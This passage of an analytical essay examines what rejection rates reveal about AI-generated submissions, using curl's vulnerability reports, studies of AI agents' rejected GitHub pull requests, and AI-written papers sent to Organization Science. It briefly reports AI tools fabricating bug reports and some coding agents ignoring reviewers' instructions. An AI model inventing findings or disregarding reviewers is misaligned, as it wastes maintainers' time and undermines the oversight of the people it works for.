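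The rejection rate also depends on who submits the reports. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, and Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. By Aisle's count, 18 vulnerabilities from its audit were published with curl's October release. A week earlier, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) had put the total for that release at 22. Aisle alone therefore found most of the confirmed vulnerabilities published with that release. Its success reflects both its tools and its skilled staff, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from better models.

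The supply of undiscovered bugs changes too. As maintainers fix what people report, a generator of constant ability should find fewer serious problems in the same code. Stenberg notes in his slides that new findings tend to be less serious. But the October release fixed curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, so the best reports had not become worse.

### A stricter filter and 45 findings

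Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability is a matter of judgment. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then decided that it was "just a bug" (*Daniel's week*, April 18, 2026). By October, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day at the busiest times. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle minor vulnerabilities in public and that he aimed to decline more reports of problems that don't hurt any users. AI tools were finding failures that required combinations of options hardly anyone would use.

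In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security problems, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the one finding that was completely wrong, the scanner recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem in a heavily examined program. The scanner is good at finding bugs but poor at judging how much they matter, and the 89% rejection rate obscures how good it is at finding them.

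The fall from 15–16% to 11% may reflect a stricter standard rather than a scanner that was worse than the April reporters, because the maintainers had meanwhile raised their requirements for the lowest severity level. If they had accepted two more of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, the rate would have been 15.6%. They could measure the effect of the stricter standard by mixing some April reports into a later batch and judging them again without looking at the old verdicts.

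The rate also depends on how the generator labels its findings. Along with the 45, the scanner sent 23 findings that it had classed as ordinary bugs. If it had also classed the 36 as ordinary bugs, it would have claimed only nine vulnerabilities, and curl would have confirmed 56% of them. If it had instead claimed all 68 findings as vulnerabilities and none of the 23 had qualified, curl would have confirmed 7%. The scanner would have been equally good at finding bugs in both cases. Aisle avoided many rejections by labelling its findings this way. In September it sent curl 160 issues already labelled as not being vulnerabilities, according to *Daniel's week* of September 25, 2026, and the maintainers agreed that most were genuine bugs.

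An earlier scan shows that one system can have a higher confirmation rate than another but a lower share of real problems. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model produced five findings about curl. *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, published by heise, reports that one was a vulnerability, one was a bug and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. The maintainers confirmed 20% as vulnerabilities, compared with 11% in November, but only 40% were real problems of any kind, compared with 91% in November. Five findings are too few to rank the two systems, and the two measures would rank them in opposite orders.

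### Why maintainers reject agents' code changes

Code changes give a more detailed picture of why proposals fail, because discussions about them are often public. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 11,048 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects and that were no longer open. The projects had rejected 4,274 (39%).

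The researchers then removed changes that no human had commented on and read a sample of 353 rejected ones. They found a visible failure by the agent in 36%, such as a failed test or a reviewer's complaint that the code didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because someone else had already made the change or because the submission was only a test. They could find no reason for the remaining 33%.

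These categories can reverse a comparison between agents. The table combines the rejection rates of two agents with the reasons in the sample.

| | Devin | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Changes rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Share of rejects with a visible agent failure | 24% | 48% |
| Visible agent failures as a share of all changes | 11% | 14% |
| The same, plus rejects with no visible reason | 25% | 24% |

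Devin's rejection rate is more than one and a half times Codex's. But the agent visibly failed in about 11% of Devin's changes and 14% of Codex's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the two failure rates would be about equal. Most of the gap in rejection rates comes from differences in workflow.

An agent can also have a high acceptance rate because reviewers help fix its work. Of the accepted changes that Peralta and colleagues read, reviewers had asked for revisions or added code themselves in 15%. This happened in 29 of 49 accepted changes from GitHub's Copilot and 1 of 167 from Codex.

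*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classified 600 changes that projects had not merged. The largest group, 38%, had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer. Another 31% were unsuitable for the project, mostly because they duplicated existing work. In 22%, the code was faulty, usually because builds or tests failed, and 2% involved problems such as an agent ignoring a reviewer's instructions. The other 6% were no longer accessible.

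The 22% is much lower than the 36% that Peralta and colleagues found, perhaps mainly because they had removed changes without human comments. Excluding the abandoned and inaccessible changes from Ehsani and colleagues' sample raises the share with faulty code to 40%. METR's maintainers had agreed to review every change in their study, so they couldn't let any lapse, and their rejections are better evidence about the code.

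Even the overall rates depend on how researchers treat changes that are still open. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same dataset as Ehsani and colleagues but leaves out open changes. Copilot's acceptance rate is 55% in that paper and 43% in Ehsani and colleagues', although both count about 2,140 accepted changes.

Nakashima and colleagues also read 109 rejected changes by human developers. Reviewers gave no reason for 62% of these, compared with 69% of the agents' rejected changes, so unexplained rejection isn't unique to AI. Nearly a third of Devin's rejected changes were closed for inactivity, partly because Devin closes its own changes if nobody responds. Reviewers cited distrust of AI-written code for only one of the agents' 545 rejected changes, though some may have kept that reason to themselves.

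The rejection rate also depends on the type of task. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects accepted 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to make code faster. As in mathematics, harder tasks can raise an agent's rejection rate even if the agent improves.

The AIDev dataset covers changes from January to August 2025, so the percentages don't describe current agents. Newer evidence on reasons for rejection is scarce. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, collected changes opened as late as September 2026, but studied what reviewers mention, not how often they reject changes. In 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' changes, reviewers named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. Such comments became more common as projects grew, whether an agent or a human wrote the change.

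curl offers a more recent but less systematic observation. In October 2026 it was receiving many more AI-assisted code changes, and *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 describes their quality as mixed, just when its AI-assisted vulnerability reports were mostly accurate. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes they submit. The project responded by allowing each contributor only two open changes at a time. By the cost rule, this makes a weak submission more expensive, because it takes up a place that a better one could have used.

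### Submissions to Organization Science

Submitting to academic journals also takes fewer hours of writing than it used to. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. They used the program Pangram to estimate how much of each abstract an AI system had written. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. The readability of abstracts fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Papers with a lot of AI-written text accounted for nearly all of both changes.

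The table covers submissions after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

Papers that scored above 30% for AI involvement raised the share rejected without review from 43% to 48%. This could have happened without the other papers getting any worse. Papers that scored between 15% and 30% did about as well as those with little or no AI involvement.

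Of the papers that were rejected or invited to revise after going to review, reviewers and editors rejected 85% of those with more than 70% AI text and 77% of those with less than 15%. As a share of all papers that had gone to review, the rejection rates were 58% and 73%. The 58% is lower than the 85% because about a third of the papers above 70% had received neither outcome, presumably because many were still under review. When submissions are growing quickly, recent papers without a decision can make a rejection rate look lower than it is.

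These differences don't show that using AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the difference is between authors. But the comparison may just be too imprecise to detect a link, since it can use only authors who submitted several papers with different amounts of AI text. Less readable papers still did worse in the same comparison. The study also can't show whether using AI for analysis helped, because Pangram can't detect that use.

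Larger rewards for publishing also seem to increase submissions. Some business schools had published noticeably more in a well-known list of journals, including this one, after a ranking began to count those publications in 2005. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had published similar amounts before the ranking. After ChatGPT appeared, the schools that had responded to the ranking increased their submissions by about 1.2 papers a year more than the others did, and the whole difference was in papers with AI scores above 15%. That fits the cost rule, since a larger reward makes weaker papers worth submitting once writing takes little effort. The researchers caution that their measure of schools' incentives is noisy.

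The journal's filter changed at the same time. To keep up, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. New editors with different standards could therefore explain some of the change in decisions. But Gartenberg and colleagues still found more desk rejections of AI-heavy papers when they compared papers handled by the same editor.

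### What the rejects reveal

The reasons for rejection are usually more informative than the rate.

| Kind of reject | Evidence about the generator | Other causes of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Its claims are unreliable | Submitters stop checking what they send |
| Minor | It finds real problems but overrates them | The filter raises its threshold |
| Duplicate | It may be correct but adds nothing new | More people use the same tools |
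| Unreviewed | Almost none | Reviewers run out of time |

Fabrication is the clearest sign of a weak generator, because no reasonable filter would accept an invented crash. At curl, fabricated reports have nearly disappeared. This is better evidence that the generator has improved than the return to a 15% confirmation rate, which depends on how maintainers distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities. But people can test an AI system's claims before submitting them, so fewer fabrications could also mean that submitters are checking more carefully.

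Duplicate reports can produce a high rejection rate even when the generator is good. If ten people run the same tool and report the same real vulnerability, the project accepts one report and rejects the other nine, so the rejection rate is 90% even though every report was correct. Elektroniktidningen reports that the same flaw can be reported several days in a row, and that Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, has seen this too.

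Minor findings are the hardest to interpret, because the filter's threshold determines how many there are. They can also take the most work to reject. Stenberg writes in his slides that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. A maintainer can easily dismiss a report about an invented function, but if the bug is real and comes with a working demonstration, the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could ever use it. As generators improve, the rejection rate can therefore stay the same while each rejection takes more work.
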